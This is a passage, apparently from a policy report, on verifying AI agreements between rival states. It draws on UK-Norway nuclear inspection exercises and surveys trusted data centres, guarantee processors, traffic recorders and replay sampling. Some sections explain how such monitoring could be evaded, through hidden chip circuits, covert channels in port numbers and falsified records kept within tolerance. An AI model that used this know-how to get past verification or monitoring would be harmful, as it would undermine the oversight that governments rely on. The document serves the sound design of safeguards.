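The inspectors swept the rooms for radiation and then sealed them. They did not want to rely on the host's seals alone, so they added glue mixed with glitter, which dries in a random pattern that is hard to copy. Later they photographed the seals and switched between the old and new pictures to spot changes. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The information barrier, which the two countries had designed together, correctly showed a green light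 all four times.

Both teams reported high confidence in the result, but that confidence deserves some doubt because nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise. The inspectors also had no way to confirm that the object was the declared bomb, a difficulty arms controllers call the *initialization problem*. Persbo and Bjorningstad ask how an inspector who cannot watch a dismantling would know that the parts did not come from a hidden stash. Britain and Norway are also allies, and their teams became friendlier as the work went on. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) warns that people can mistake trust in each other for confidence in the process.

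A second exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, was less friendly. The inspectors were Norwegian, and the hosts had been told to put security first. The hosts withheld the building plans, would not discuss how the warhead container was made, and used ambiguous language. The inspectors left without knowing how someone might divert material or fool the detector, so they could not plan an inspection. The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on terms and procedures well before a visit. Both states in the shared enclave should receive the plans of every room and server before they agree to its rules.

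In 2012, the countries tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and afterwards made its calculations more accurate. They also wrote its software twice, once in Ada, a high-level language, and once in assembly code, which is closer to the instructions the processor carries out, to see which version was easier to authenticate. The project later published the detailed algorithm, and *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) analysed how robust it was.

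The barrier remained a research tool. Norway and the United Kingdom said several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection, and a solution would depend on the treaty it served. No treaty required the inspections they were practising. According to NTI, Norway has since shared the lessons with the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a forum where countries with and without nuclear weapons compare methods.

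### Electronics simple enough to check

The British and Norwegian engineers built their barrier from standard parts so that inspectors could check it for changes. At an inspector's request, the host could replace a module before use and hand over the old one for examination. Inspectors could not examine the data-processing module after use because it had handled secret data, even though the barrier deleted its data after each result.

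Modern electronics are hard to check in this way. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that earlier projects struggled to show that their instruments had no hidden switches or side channels, which are unintended ways for information to escape. Kütt and Glaser tried the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. A chip designed then is unlikely to contain a hidden switch meant for a warhead inspection decades later. Their prototype connects a radiation detector to an Apple IIe computer, and they report that it can detect subtle differences between radiation signatures in two to three minutes.

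A 6502 processor could not run an AI model, or even hash one in a reasonable time, but it could count how often a safety test has run, or compare two short hashes and switch on a light. For small jobs like these, the enclave should use the simplest processor that can do the work, with no radio or other unneeded functions.

### Random choice and dismantling

A host is less likely to rig an instrument if it does not know which one the inspectors will use. Suppose the host delivers ten identical instruments. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and take four others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged $n$ of the ten, it succeeds only if the inspectors use a rigged instrument and dismantle none of the others. The probability is

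$$P = \frac{n}{10} \times \binom{10-n}{4} \Big/ \binom{9}{4}$$

The host's best choice is to rig two instruments, which gives it an 11 per cent chance of success and a 67 per cent chance of getting caught. These figures assume that dismantling always reveals the tampering, which is more plausible for a 6502 processor than for an AI chip. The host must also finish its own examination before the draw, because otherwise it could tamper with the chosen instrument.

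The instruments that inspectors take home have never been near anything secret, so the host has little reason to refuse to let them leave. In the enclave, A and B would each be host and inspector at different times. Both should be able to take units home, and neither should control which units are drawn.

Random choice works less well for the servers. Suppose the operator buys 140 and the inspectorate dismantles 12 at random, leaving 128 for the hall. If someone has rigged 20 of them, the inspectorate has about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is rigged, the chance falls to 9 per cent, and that one server could be enough to steal A's model. Dismantling more servers would help, but each contains eight expensive accelerators.

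### Seals, custody and unexpected results

After the draw, both sides have to keep the chosen equipment under *continuous custody*, meaning they can account for it at every moment. Glitter seals let two parties share this task. The operator could supply the seals for the servers, and A and B could each add a random pattern and keep their own photographs. The inspectorate should test the seals on the actual server cases, in the heat of the hall, before anyone orders thousands of them. The British inspectors also found that they had to plan seals, cameras and radiation checks together, because each had gaps that the others could cover.

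A seal may break because someone cheated or because its glue failed. Measuring instruments can also give wrong readings. If an information barrier wrongly shows red for 1 per cent of genuine containers, an inspection of 1,000 of them will produce about ten false alarms. Checking every red result on a second instrument with the same error rate would reduce the expected number to 0.1, provided that the two instruments' errors are independent. If both run the same faulty software, the second may give the same wrong result.

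The enclave's rules should therefore specify what happens after an unexpected result, including an anomaly in its logs. The affected server should stop accepting jobs but stay sealed, and experts from both states should repeat the check with a known sample and different equipment. If they cannot explain the result, the inspectorate should record it as unresolved and open a wider inspection by a fixed deadline. During the 2009 exercise, the inspectors kept asking for more than the two sides had agreed, and the hosts became less flexible. Rules written in advance would make it harder for either state to dismiss every fault or treat it as proof of bad faith.

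### Assurance, secrecy and tolerated doubt

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to investigate might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (2026), published by the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from technical experts.

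The article applies this argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask for lists of chips, network traffic and details of the job. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power and which sites do national security work. If the country hides such details, doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more checks.

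Better analysis could give inspectors more assurance but also expose more about the inspected party. AI tools that help find a forbidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could store the reports and analyse them again with better tools in ten years. The article therefore calls for inspected parties to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and disclosed. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this can work against a determined state.

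An information barrier limits what an inspection result reveals, but the enclave's administrative records can also reveal sensitive information. If B can see that A ran 40 jobs in May and 400 in June, it learns that A's research has sped up. The inspectorate could keep the detailed records and tell B only that every job had approval, but B would then depend more heavily on the inspectorate. Only the governments can decide whether to accept that dependence, just as only they can decide whether to accept the calculated 11 per cent chance that a rigged instrument goes unnoticed.

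The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more optimistic about some AI agreements. It argues that agreements resembling past ones to share sensitive information or dual-use resources are roughly as verifiable as those were, as long as the sharing state thinks the risk of misuse is tolerable. That argument does not cover most of what the shared enclave would do. The initiative treats checking the content of computations as a fundamentally new challenge, and thinks a scalable way to check very sensitive computations might take a few years of intense effort to develop. The initiative and *Proving the Negative* disagree more about the general outlook than about this kind of facility.

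### Where the comparison with warheads fails

The Trilateral instrument made three checks on plutonium, and the limits could stay the same for years. An enclave's equipment has to evaluate each new program a tenant proposes, and a software update can change that equipment. The enclave's accelerators are also far harder to inspect than a 6502, which has a few thousand transistors, while an Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion.

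A radiation detector is separate from the warhead it measures, so inspectors can replace or dismantle it without touching the weapon. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor that runs the secret job also produces the evidence about it, so inspectors can't replace that processor without replacing part of the machine they are inspecting.

The 1 per cent yardstick does not transfer well either. One per cent of the illustrative enclave is about ten accelerators. At $10^{15}$ operations per second each, they would need more than three years to reach the treaty limit of $10^{24}$ operations discussed earlier, so a small diversion might not matter for training. But a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector could not detect the theft by counting A's files, as one can detect missing plutonium by measuring how much is left.

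Computers make some parts of the task easier. No detector in the UK-Norway exercises could confirm that the object was the declared bomb, but a hash can confirm that a file is exactly the one A committed to, though it can't show that A declared its best model. A and B can also rehearse with harmless models as often as they like, while tests with plutonium need a licensed nuclear site.

The nuclear procedures are therefore best suited to the small devices around the cluster, although some researchers hope to apply them to AI chips too. A and B could jointly design the run counter, the filter that releases results, and the sensors in the hall, then order many identical copies of each and dismantle most of them. These devices would cost little compared with the accelerators, so the states could afford to destroy nine for every one they use.

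## Proposals for a mutually verified data centre

Jointly designed counters and sensors still need a building that both states trust. Three groups of researchers have each proposed such a building, mainly to check evidence from other data centres, which takes far fewer chips than hosting the parties' own workloads.

### Three designs for a checking facility

Baker and colleagues propose *trusted clusters*, small groups of chips that both sides can physically secure together. Operators would keep records of the jobs run in their ordinary data centres, and sensors would measure quantities such as electricity use. The trusted cluster would then test whether the recorded jobs give the recorded results, and whether together they account for all the computing the sensors measured. States could apply this to AI chips already in use, because only the trusted cluster's own chips would need such strong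 physical security. Baker and colleagues list building these clusters as an unsolved research problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a *mutually trusted data centre*, which every party believes is secure enough not to leak anything sensitive about the jobs checked there. The data centre would help show that known chips are not secretly carrying out a large training run. The operator would keep a register of what each chip did, and the verifier would re-run some of those jobs in the trusted facility. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

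Suppose a hypothetical cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. A training run of $10^{24}$ operations, the treaty limit discussed earlier, would take about 278,000 chip-hours. The cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator can leave at most 3.9 per cent of them unexplained. If the operator could spread a prohibited run over a year, the allowance falls to 0.3 per cent. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted infrastructure for this "a tall order".

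Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre with a broader purpose. It would check the commitments from state A's own data centres against encrypted copies of the originals. It would also run state B's secret tests on A's code, data and models, and release only the results. The site could use the confidential computing features of existing chips. Inspectors would check the equipment, and human *assessors* could examine code or data on site when the result of an automatic test is unclear.

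Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to keep A from using a new model until the checks are complete. Hardware in A's data centre would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each state. Once the model had passed its tests at the neutral site, B would hand over its key and A would unlock its own copy. B would never see the model. If the results were inconsistent, B could keep its key until A explained them.

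This gives A a strong reason to cooperate, but B could also hold an expensive model hostage. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the agreement ends and A has to train the model again. A standard could reduce this risk by having the inspectorate hold B's key and release it on a fixed date unless a test has failed.

### From checking evidence to hosting the main work

A checking facility can be small because it examines only a sample. If it re-runs 0.1 per cent of the work of 100,000 accelerators at the same speed, it needs 100 accelerators, and 128 would leave some in reserve. It also has to be large enough for the biggest single job. One server of eight B300s can run a trained trillion-parameter model, but training one commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. That comes to 16 terabytes, which would fill 56 B300s before counting intermediate results.

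The table compares a facility of this size with the illustrative enclave and with a data centre for the states' main work. Its figures use two invented values, half a day per server for a pair of inspectors and a 5 per cent annual failure rate for accelerators.

| | Checking facility | Illustrative enclave | Main-work data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 128 | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| Servers | 16 | 128 | 12,500 |
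| First inspection by one pair | 8 days | 64 days | 6,250 days |
| Failed accelerators | 6 a year | 1 a week | 14 a day |

Inspecting the largest site in one working year would take about 25 pairs of inspectors. Harack and colleagues think repeated full inspections of all the world's AI chips would be infeasible, since Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. They would use inspectors for the first full check, for repairs and for random or requested visits.

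The type of work matters as much as the number of chips. A checking facility can run slowly on older chips and release a few words a day. A data centre for main work needs the newest chips and must send out finished models or a constant stream of answers to users. Harack and colleagues warn that even a verifier who inspects all the data leaving a site cannot know its full meaning. Because a main-work site sends out far more data, its operator has many more opportunities to hide something.

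Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting a large hall by dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a model that answers questions in text but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The illustrative enclave would have eight groups. This arrangement would suit a hall used for safety tests or everyday use of finished models, but it would defeat the purpose of one built for training.

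States A and B should start with a checking facility, because if the agreement collapses, each loses only a few servers instead of the machines its industry depends on. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, an agreement would have to cover the small sites too, and the checking facility would receive evidence from all of them.

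### Choosing a host and building the hall

The location affects what each state expects to happen if the other leaves the agreement. If A hosts the facility and withdraws, it keeps the building, the machines and the guards. A neutral host would avoid this problem but might seize the site. Harack and colleagues mention hardware that stops working after a seizure, similar to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The enclave's servers could erase their decryption keys if they lose contact with both states. A power cut would then interrupt the work, but the encrypted data would survive and could be decrypted once the key services supplied new copies of the keys.

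The site should be far from military bases and other secret facilities, so that inspectors can visit without seeing anything unrelated to their task. Harack and colleagues expect data-centre inspections to be less sensitive than earlier missile inspections, because a person walking through the hall sees little more than the layout, machines and cables. They also propose research into data centres in shipping containers, for armed forces that refuse to reveal where their chips are. Both sides would inspect a container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location. But the monitoring data could reveal that location, because a rival can calculate the positions of several sensors if they record the exact time of a loud sound or an electromagnetic pulse.

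Inspectors can see everything inside the walls only during construction, so teams from both states should be present whenever builders close a wall, floor or cable duct, and should photograph the inside first. They should also test the finished hall for radio signals. Cutting the wires that leave a building is fairly easy, but Harack and colleagues warn that blocking every electromagnetic signal is much harder, and that sound or staff can also carry information out. Small drones could bring a transmitter in.

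### Chips from the factory to the rack

Both states will want to know where each chip has been before it reaches the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every relevant AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. Few sites need monitoring because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips require. According to the paper, tracking is technically sufficient to keep chips out of hidden data centres, although diverting chips gets easier when a violation requires fewer of them.

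The enclave faces a different risk, because a thief may need only one altered chip. Tracking can show that a chip came from the right factory and that nobody replaced it on the way, but not that the factory made the agreed design. The inspectorate could lower the risk by buying from ordinary stock without saying where the chips will go. A supplier targeting the enclave would then have to alter many chips, and each altered chip would give somebody another chance to find the change. This would not stop a supplier willing to alter every chip it makes.

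The register made when the chips arrive would normally identify each chip by its secret key. Harack and colleagues think photographs of glitter on the chip could also be used, if physical inspections are the only source of updates. Before the servers are sealed, experts from both states would compare them with approved photographs.

Once the servers are running, the inspectorate could send attestation challenges as often as every few seconds. Anyone who took a chip to a laboratory would then interrupt its responses, unless they had already copied the key. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often fail on their own, so the inspectorate would need to check any missed responses against camera footage and measurements of electricity use.

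### Access, monitoring and repairs

Nobody should enter the hall alone. A technician from one state could work while an inspector from the other watches, and guards at the single entrance would search both of them as they enter and leave. The rules may become long, as they did for START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, whose verification protocol has 500 pages.

Harack and colleagues suggest ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors, which together could detect tampering without showing what the chips are calculating. But someone who reads a GPU's electricity use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even with confidential computing switched on. Electricity totals for larger groups of machines do not carry the same risk. The standard should therefore set a maximum sampling rate for each sensor, and cameras should not have a clear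 view of the servers' flickering status lights.

Repairs create the most opportunities for tampering. In the illustrative enclave, with about one failed accelerator a week, someone would have to open a server roughly 50 times a year. The operator could instead take the affected servers out of service and repair them together once a month, with both states watching. This would reduce the number of supervised repair sessions from about 50 a year to 12 and leave only about two of the 128 servers idle on average. Spare parts should arrive with the original chips, pass the same inspection and stay under seal in the building.

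### Parts that leave the hall

A broken server can still contain secrets, because storage drives and the small chips that hold firmware keep their contents for years. The main memory of a processor or GPU loses its contents after the power goes off, though not always immediately. Manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty, so the enclave has to buy its equipment on terms that let it keep those parts.

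The simplest rule is that nothing that can store data leaves the site intact. The site therefore needs its own repair workshop and a machine for grinding up drives and circuit boards, with inspectors from both states watching. Deleting the encryption key should already make the drives unreadable, but someone might find a flaw in the encryption years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes registers that track each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. In the enclave, a chip should stay on the register until inspectors from both states sign a record that they saw it destroyed.

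### Why advanced chips escape inspection

Suppose someone adds a small circuit to the design of an AI chip. When a certain pattern appears in the data, the circuit copies a decryption key or turns off a protection. The chip otherwise works normally, and it would pass attestation because it holds a genuine key and runs the approved software.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ways to detect or prevent such changes between design and manufacture, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and colleagues) lists three of the attacks from the survey. A company that sells ready-made parts of chip designs can hide something in them. A factory can change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which alters their behaviour but not the wiring.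 Whoever assembles the finished package can insert a different piece of silicon. No software update can repair any of these once the chip is in use.

Inspecting the finished chip does not solve the problem. An inspector can photograph one layer under a microscope, remove it and photograph the next, but this destroys the chip. A modern AI chip has dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover the whole design this way. They also know of no method for proving that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip is weak evidence about another. An inspector with a complete scan would still have to compare it with the design files, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

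The states could instead jointly inspect chip production, but Harack and colleagues think this may be politically impossible for advanced chips unless someone finds a way to hide trade secrets from the inspectors. Companies such as Nvidia and TSMC owe part of their lead to those secrets, which their home governments also guard as a matter of national security.

Several companies in the supply chain could also collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that most chip designers have no factories and rely on foreign ones, especially for the most advanced chips. It rates the severity of the threat from different colluding parties. As with Apple's roots of trust, a standard should cover who controls each supplier as well as how many suppliers there are.

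### Layers, sampling and mixed suppliers

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the chips whose failure would do most harm. Neutral organisations could do the checks and share the findings without exposing companies' secrets. Varying the strictness of the checks would save effort on the enclave's network switches, cameras and power supplies, which need different levels of care. It would save less on the accelerators, because every one that loads A's model belongs in the strictest group.

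Harack and colleagues note that random sampling can work against a cheater who must alter many chips, for example to hide a large training run. It offers little protection against a single rigged server, as the earlier example of dismantling 12 servers showed.

Buying from different suppliers can protect the accuracy of a result but may make theft easier. Suppose that each of two suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of having sold chips with a flaw that a hostile state can use. The enclave runs the safety test on both makes of chip and releases "pass" only if both agree. A false pass then requires flaws in both, while a thief needs only one:

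$$P(\text{false pass possible}) = 0.1^2 = 1\%, \qquad P(\text{theft possible}) = 1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

With a single supplier, both figures would be 10 per cent. State B, which fears a false pass, would therefore prefer two suppliers, while state A, which fears theft of its model, would prefer one it trusts. Different chips also round numbers differently, so a model close to the pass mark might pass on one chip and fail on another.

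Ordinary security gives both states some protection even if a chip contains a hidden circuit, because a circuit that copies A's weights still has to get them out of the building. If the hall blocks radio signals, releases one word at a fixed time and destroys every drive, a thief has few ways to collect the data. A site that serves thousands of users cannot close so many routes, which is the strongest argument for a checking facility. Isolation does not prevent a circuit from falsifying a result, so B would still want some tests repeated on another make of chip.

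For small devices, the states could manufacture simple chips like the 6502 together. Cankaya and colleagues favour chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An attacker at the factory does not know what each part of such a chip will do, so planting a useful flaw is harder. Like the 6502, these chips are too slow to run a leading AI model.

### A sealed processor beside the AI chip

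Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put a simpler, trustworthy processor next to the complicated AI chip. This *guarantee processor* would produce claims that others could verify about what the AI chip has done and will do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the idea and belongs to a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Aarne and Petrie expect FlexHEG to offer the greatest advantages in international agreements.

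The guarantee processor and the AI chip would share a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data for the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could count the chip's operations, save copies of its memory for later checks, or stop it from connecting to unapproved chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to build the guarantee processor from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which both states could study.

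This would let A and B use AI chips that neither can fully inspect. A hidden circuit in the AI chip could send data out only through the guarantee processor, provided the enclosure has no other exit. But the circuit could disguise stolen data as normal output. It could also give wrong answers, which the guarantee processor would detect only if it repeated some of the calculations or compared the answers with another chip's.

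The guarantee processor has to be simple enough to inspect and fast enough to keep up with the traffic it examines. An Nvidia H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. Harack and colleagues expect processors that people can inspect after manufacture to be slower than the most advanced ones. For large models, they would put the guarantee hardware around a whole group of chips, where it has less traffic to examine, but it would then not examine the traffic between chips inside the group.

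In some versions, the enclosure destroys the AI chip if it detects tampering. In a shared enclave, an earthquake or a cooling failure might set off all 1,024 enclosures at once and destroy every chip. It would be safer to erase the decryption keys and lock the chip until inspectors from both states have examined it. The encrypted data would be just as unreadable, and a false alarm would interrupt work for days instead of destroying the hardware.

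### Changing the rules by joint consent

The rules in a guarantee processor will need changes as AI develops. Baker and colleagues warn that verification equipment which can also enforce rules is open to abuse, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Changes to the rules need the same protection. The processor could hold the public keys of both states and accept a new rule file $R$ with version number $v$ only if both have signed

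$$H(R \,\|\, v)$$

and $v$ is higher than the current number. Otherwise someone could reinstall an old, weaker set of rules that both states once signed.

Suppose the rules allow jobs of up to $10^{23}$ operations. Researchers then discover how to train a dangerous model with a tenth of that, and B asks for a lower limit. If A refuses, the old limit stays, because requiring joint consent always favours the state that prefers the existing rules. Giving the inspectorate a third key and requiring any two signatures would break the deadlock, but two parties could then impose new rules on the third, so rival states would probably insist on unanimity.

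The rules could expire after a year unless A and B renew them, which would put pressure on both states to negotiate. The two states would have to agree at the start on what happens if they don't renew. If all jobs stop, either state can close the enclave by letting the rules expire. If all limits disappear, the state that wants fewer rules has no reason to negotiate. A better fallback would permit only a short list of jobs that both already accept, such as the safety test.

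Security fixes should go through the same 72-hour joint review as server software, because a change to the guarantee processor's software could alter how it counts operations even if the written rules stay the same.

### Estimates of time and difficulty

Harack and colleagues judge that states could probably verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort. They think monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and customers replace much of their existing hardware.

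Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also expected most of the other mechanisms to need years of research. Baker and colleagues agree that some versions could fit existing chips, but think the strongest would require redesigned hardware around the chip.

Cankaya and colleagues cite two later efforts: a 2025 proposal by James Petrie to put a monitoring device into the memory package next to an AI chip, and TamperSec, a 2026 project on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also from 2026, repeats an earlier assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no functional prototypes. The estimate of less than two years therefore looks optimistic unless a government or large company pays for the work.

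Securing the building may take longer than making the devices. According to Harack and colleagues, experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and changing that will take years. They point to the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Engineers began developing equipment to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory years before the two countries signed it. States A and B could likewise build a trial facility before they agree on what it will enforce. Cankaya and colleagues think a single server or rack could stand in for the checking cluster in an early test, while a full-sized site would mainly have to prove its physical security.

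## Recording traffic at the boundary and replaying samples

The checking facilities in these proposals need evidence from working data centres, and neither state will accept evidence that the other could forge. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting this evidence where the cables enter and leave the guarded area. A recorder there would hash all the traffic, and each side would later repeat a random sample of the recorded work on its own computers, so that the two sides would never have to trust the same processor.

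*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies such a recorder, called the Secure Gateway Device. Both papers describe designs, not working systems. A software simulation of part of the device handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits per second. Other engineers have built equipment that does parts of the job at full speed, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to record its network traffic.

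### One request, from recording to verdict

Suppose state A operates a data centre, state B is the verifier, and a user sends a question to A's model.

1. The question enters through a cable with a recorder on it, and the answer leaves the same way. The recorder receives both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic.
2. The recorder hashes the stream in slices of a fixed size. It makes no attempt to find where an answer begins or ends, which keeps its circuits simple.
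3. The hashes travel to B over an optical fibre that also gives A a copy. A recomputes them to confirm that the recorder sent nothing else. Both states note when each hash arrives, because a timestamp from the recorder could hide a message in its last digits.
4. A keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which lists the requests in each slice.
5. Weeks later, B picks one of the hashes at random and challenges A to explain it.
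6. A sends the matching slice, the model and the settings to a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters, of which A trusts one, B another and a third party the last.
7. Each cluster checks the slice against its hash, runs the model on the question again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also checks whether the job obeyed the rules.
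8. If the clusters agree, the room releases a short verdict to both states. When nothing is wrong, the verdict can consist of the challenged hash alone.

A slice rarely contains exactly one answer. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 network packets per slice, each carrying one token (a word or part of a word). If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To explain that hash, A has to produce both requests. Very small slices would be unsafe because B could guess their contents by hashing each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and checking for a match. A slice of 100 packets would prevent this.

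Three outcomes end the check early. If A cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the challenge. If the replay gives a different answer, A may have declared false settings or run a different job, or the equipment may be faulty. If the three clusters produce different results, the room releases no verdict and an investigation follows.

The shared enclave would need one change: each tenant's records would stay in the building under the tenant's own encryption, because the operator would have to keep the traffic but is not allowed to read it. The recorder could hash the encrypted traffic, which the design permits. After a challenge, the tenant's key service would release the key to the sealed room, and refusing to release it would count as failing. Records of the safety test would contain both A's model and B's questions, so the room would need keys from both A and B.

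Storing all this traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. At the same rate per chip, the illustrative enclave would need to store 13 petabytes a year, which would fill about €230,000 worth.

### Simple optical parts that both sides can inspect

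B's recorder handles A's secrets, so A needs to know exactly what comes out of it. Neither state can rule out hidden circuits in the other's chips, so the design relies on circuit-free parts to control where information goes.

The most important part is a *passive splitter*. The simplest kind is two glass fibres melted together so that light entering one continues into both. The splitter has no electronics or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Either state could remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory. With a splitter on the outgoing fibre, A receives the same hashes as B and can compare them with its own.

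For messages that should travel only one way, such as B's challenges, the sending device has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving device has a detector but no laser. A can add splitters on both sides of the link to look for light going the wrong way.

B's recorder could send correct hashes and still leak secrets by varying the colour or timing of the light. A therefore puts its own relay on the fibre. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the hashes on with a new laser, at times the recorder cannot influence. B has no reason to trust A's relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to B's equipment for comparison.

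Traffic from A's servers to the outside world can also contain hidden messages. Each network connection has a port number that one party can choose. Someone who made 1,000 connections a second, using port 5000 for "0" and port 5001 for "1", could send about 10 megabytes a day. The Secure Gateway Device would overwrite such numbers with random ones, but whoever supplied the random numbers could hide messages in them.

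Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a digital coin flip. Each state's device commits to a number, $a$ or $b$, and reveals it only after the other has committed. The gateway then uses

$$r = a \oplus b$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever the two numbers have different bits and 0 elsewhere. If $a$ is 0110 and $b$ is 1010, then $r$ is 1100. As long as one state chose its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

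The replay clusters need fast AI chips, which neither state can fully inspect. Cankaya would use a small, simple computer to control each one. This computer would give the AI chip the question but withhold the recorded answer, so a rigged chip could not fake a match by copying it. The computer would then compare the chip's answer with the recorded one.

People still have to guard the building and check that every cable runs through a recorder. An attacker could also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret. Cankaya acknowledges this but notes that the attack would have to defeat every layer at once, each time, without anyone noticing.

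### How many records to replay

If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, a verifier making 3,200 checks has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.01 per cent are false, it needs about 30,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a data centre with 200,000 chips needs no more checks than one with 1,000.

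The formula assumes that the operator cannot change a record after learning that the verifier will check it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) explains that the data holder must therefore commit to everything before the draw, and that a holder who makes the draw can pick favourable items. The paper also notes that when several independent servers register a commitment, network delays can lead them to assign it to different rounds of the draw, and so to different samples. If A, B and the inspectorate each keep the enclave's hashes, they should draw only from records that are at least, say, an hour old.

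The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only with probability $d$, the formula becomes $1-(1-pd)^k$. Suppose the replay allows so much variation that nine out of ten false records pass. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, the chance of detecting any of them with 3,200 checks then falls from 96 to 27 per cent. A method of falsifying records that always stays within the permitted variation would escape any number of checks. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes a similar argument in its title.

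Finally, the formula measures the share of false records, not the harm they do. The 200,000-GPU data centre in Cankaya's example handles about 17 billion requests a day. At the same rate per GPU, the illustrative enclave would handle 87 million, so a 0.1 per cent share of false records would be 87,000 a day. If only one request matters, such as one for help with a biological weapon, 3,200 random checks have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of including it.

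Such odds would hardly deter anyone. Cankaya uses a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a cheat who wants to stay hidden holds back if

$$q \times C > G$$

Here $q$ is the probability of getting caught, $C$ is the loss from getting caught and $G$ is the expected gain. If $q$ is 96 per cent, the loss needs to be only slightly larger than the gain, but if $q$ is 1 in 27,000, the loss would have to be 27,000 times the gain.

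Larger jobs are easier to find. The safety test uses 32 accelerators for six hours, or 192 chip-hours, and the enclave has 737,280 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose someone disguises a forbidden job of that size as permitted work, and that replaying any one hour of it on one chip would expose it. The inspectorate would need about 11,500 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, which would occupy 16 accelerators for the whole month. If replaying one minute were enough, the same number of checks would occupy them for about 12 hours.

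The enclave should therefore not rely on random sampling to check its most important jobs. The inspectorate could replay every safety test in full and randomly sample the many small requests. It could also screen every request with a program that uses little compute, then replay the suspicious ones. Cankaya points out that stored records can be checked later with better software, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

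### Undeclared work on known machines

A random sample of records can't reveal a job that left no record, and the operator might run a secret training job that sends nothing out while it runs. Cankaya combines several controls against such jobs.

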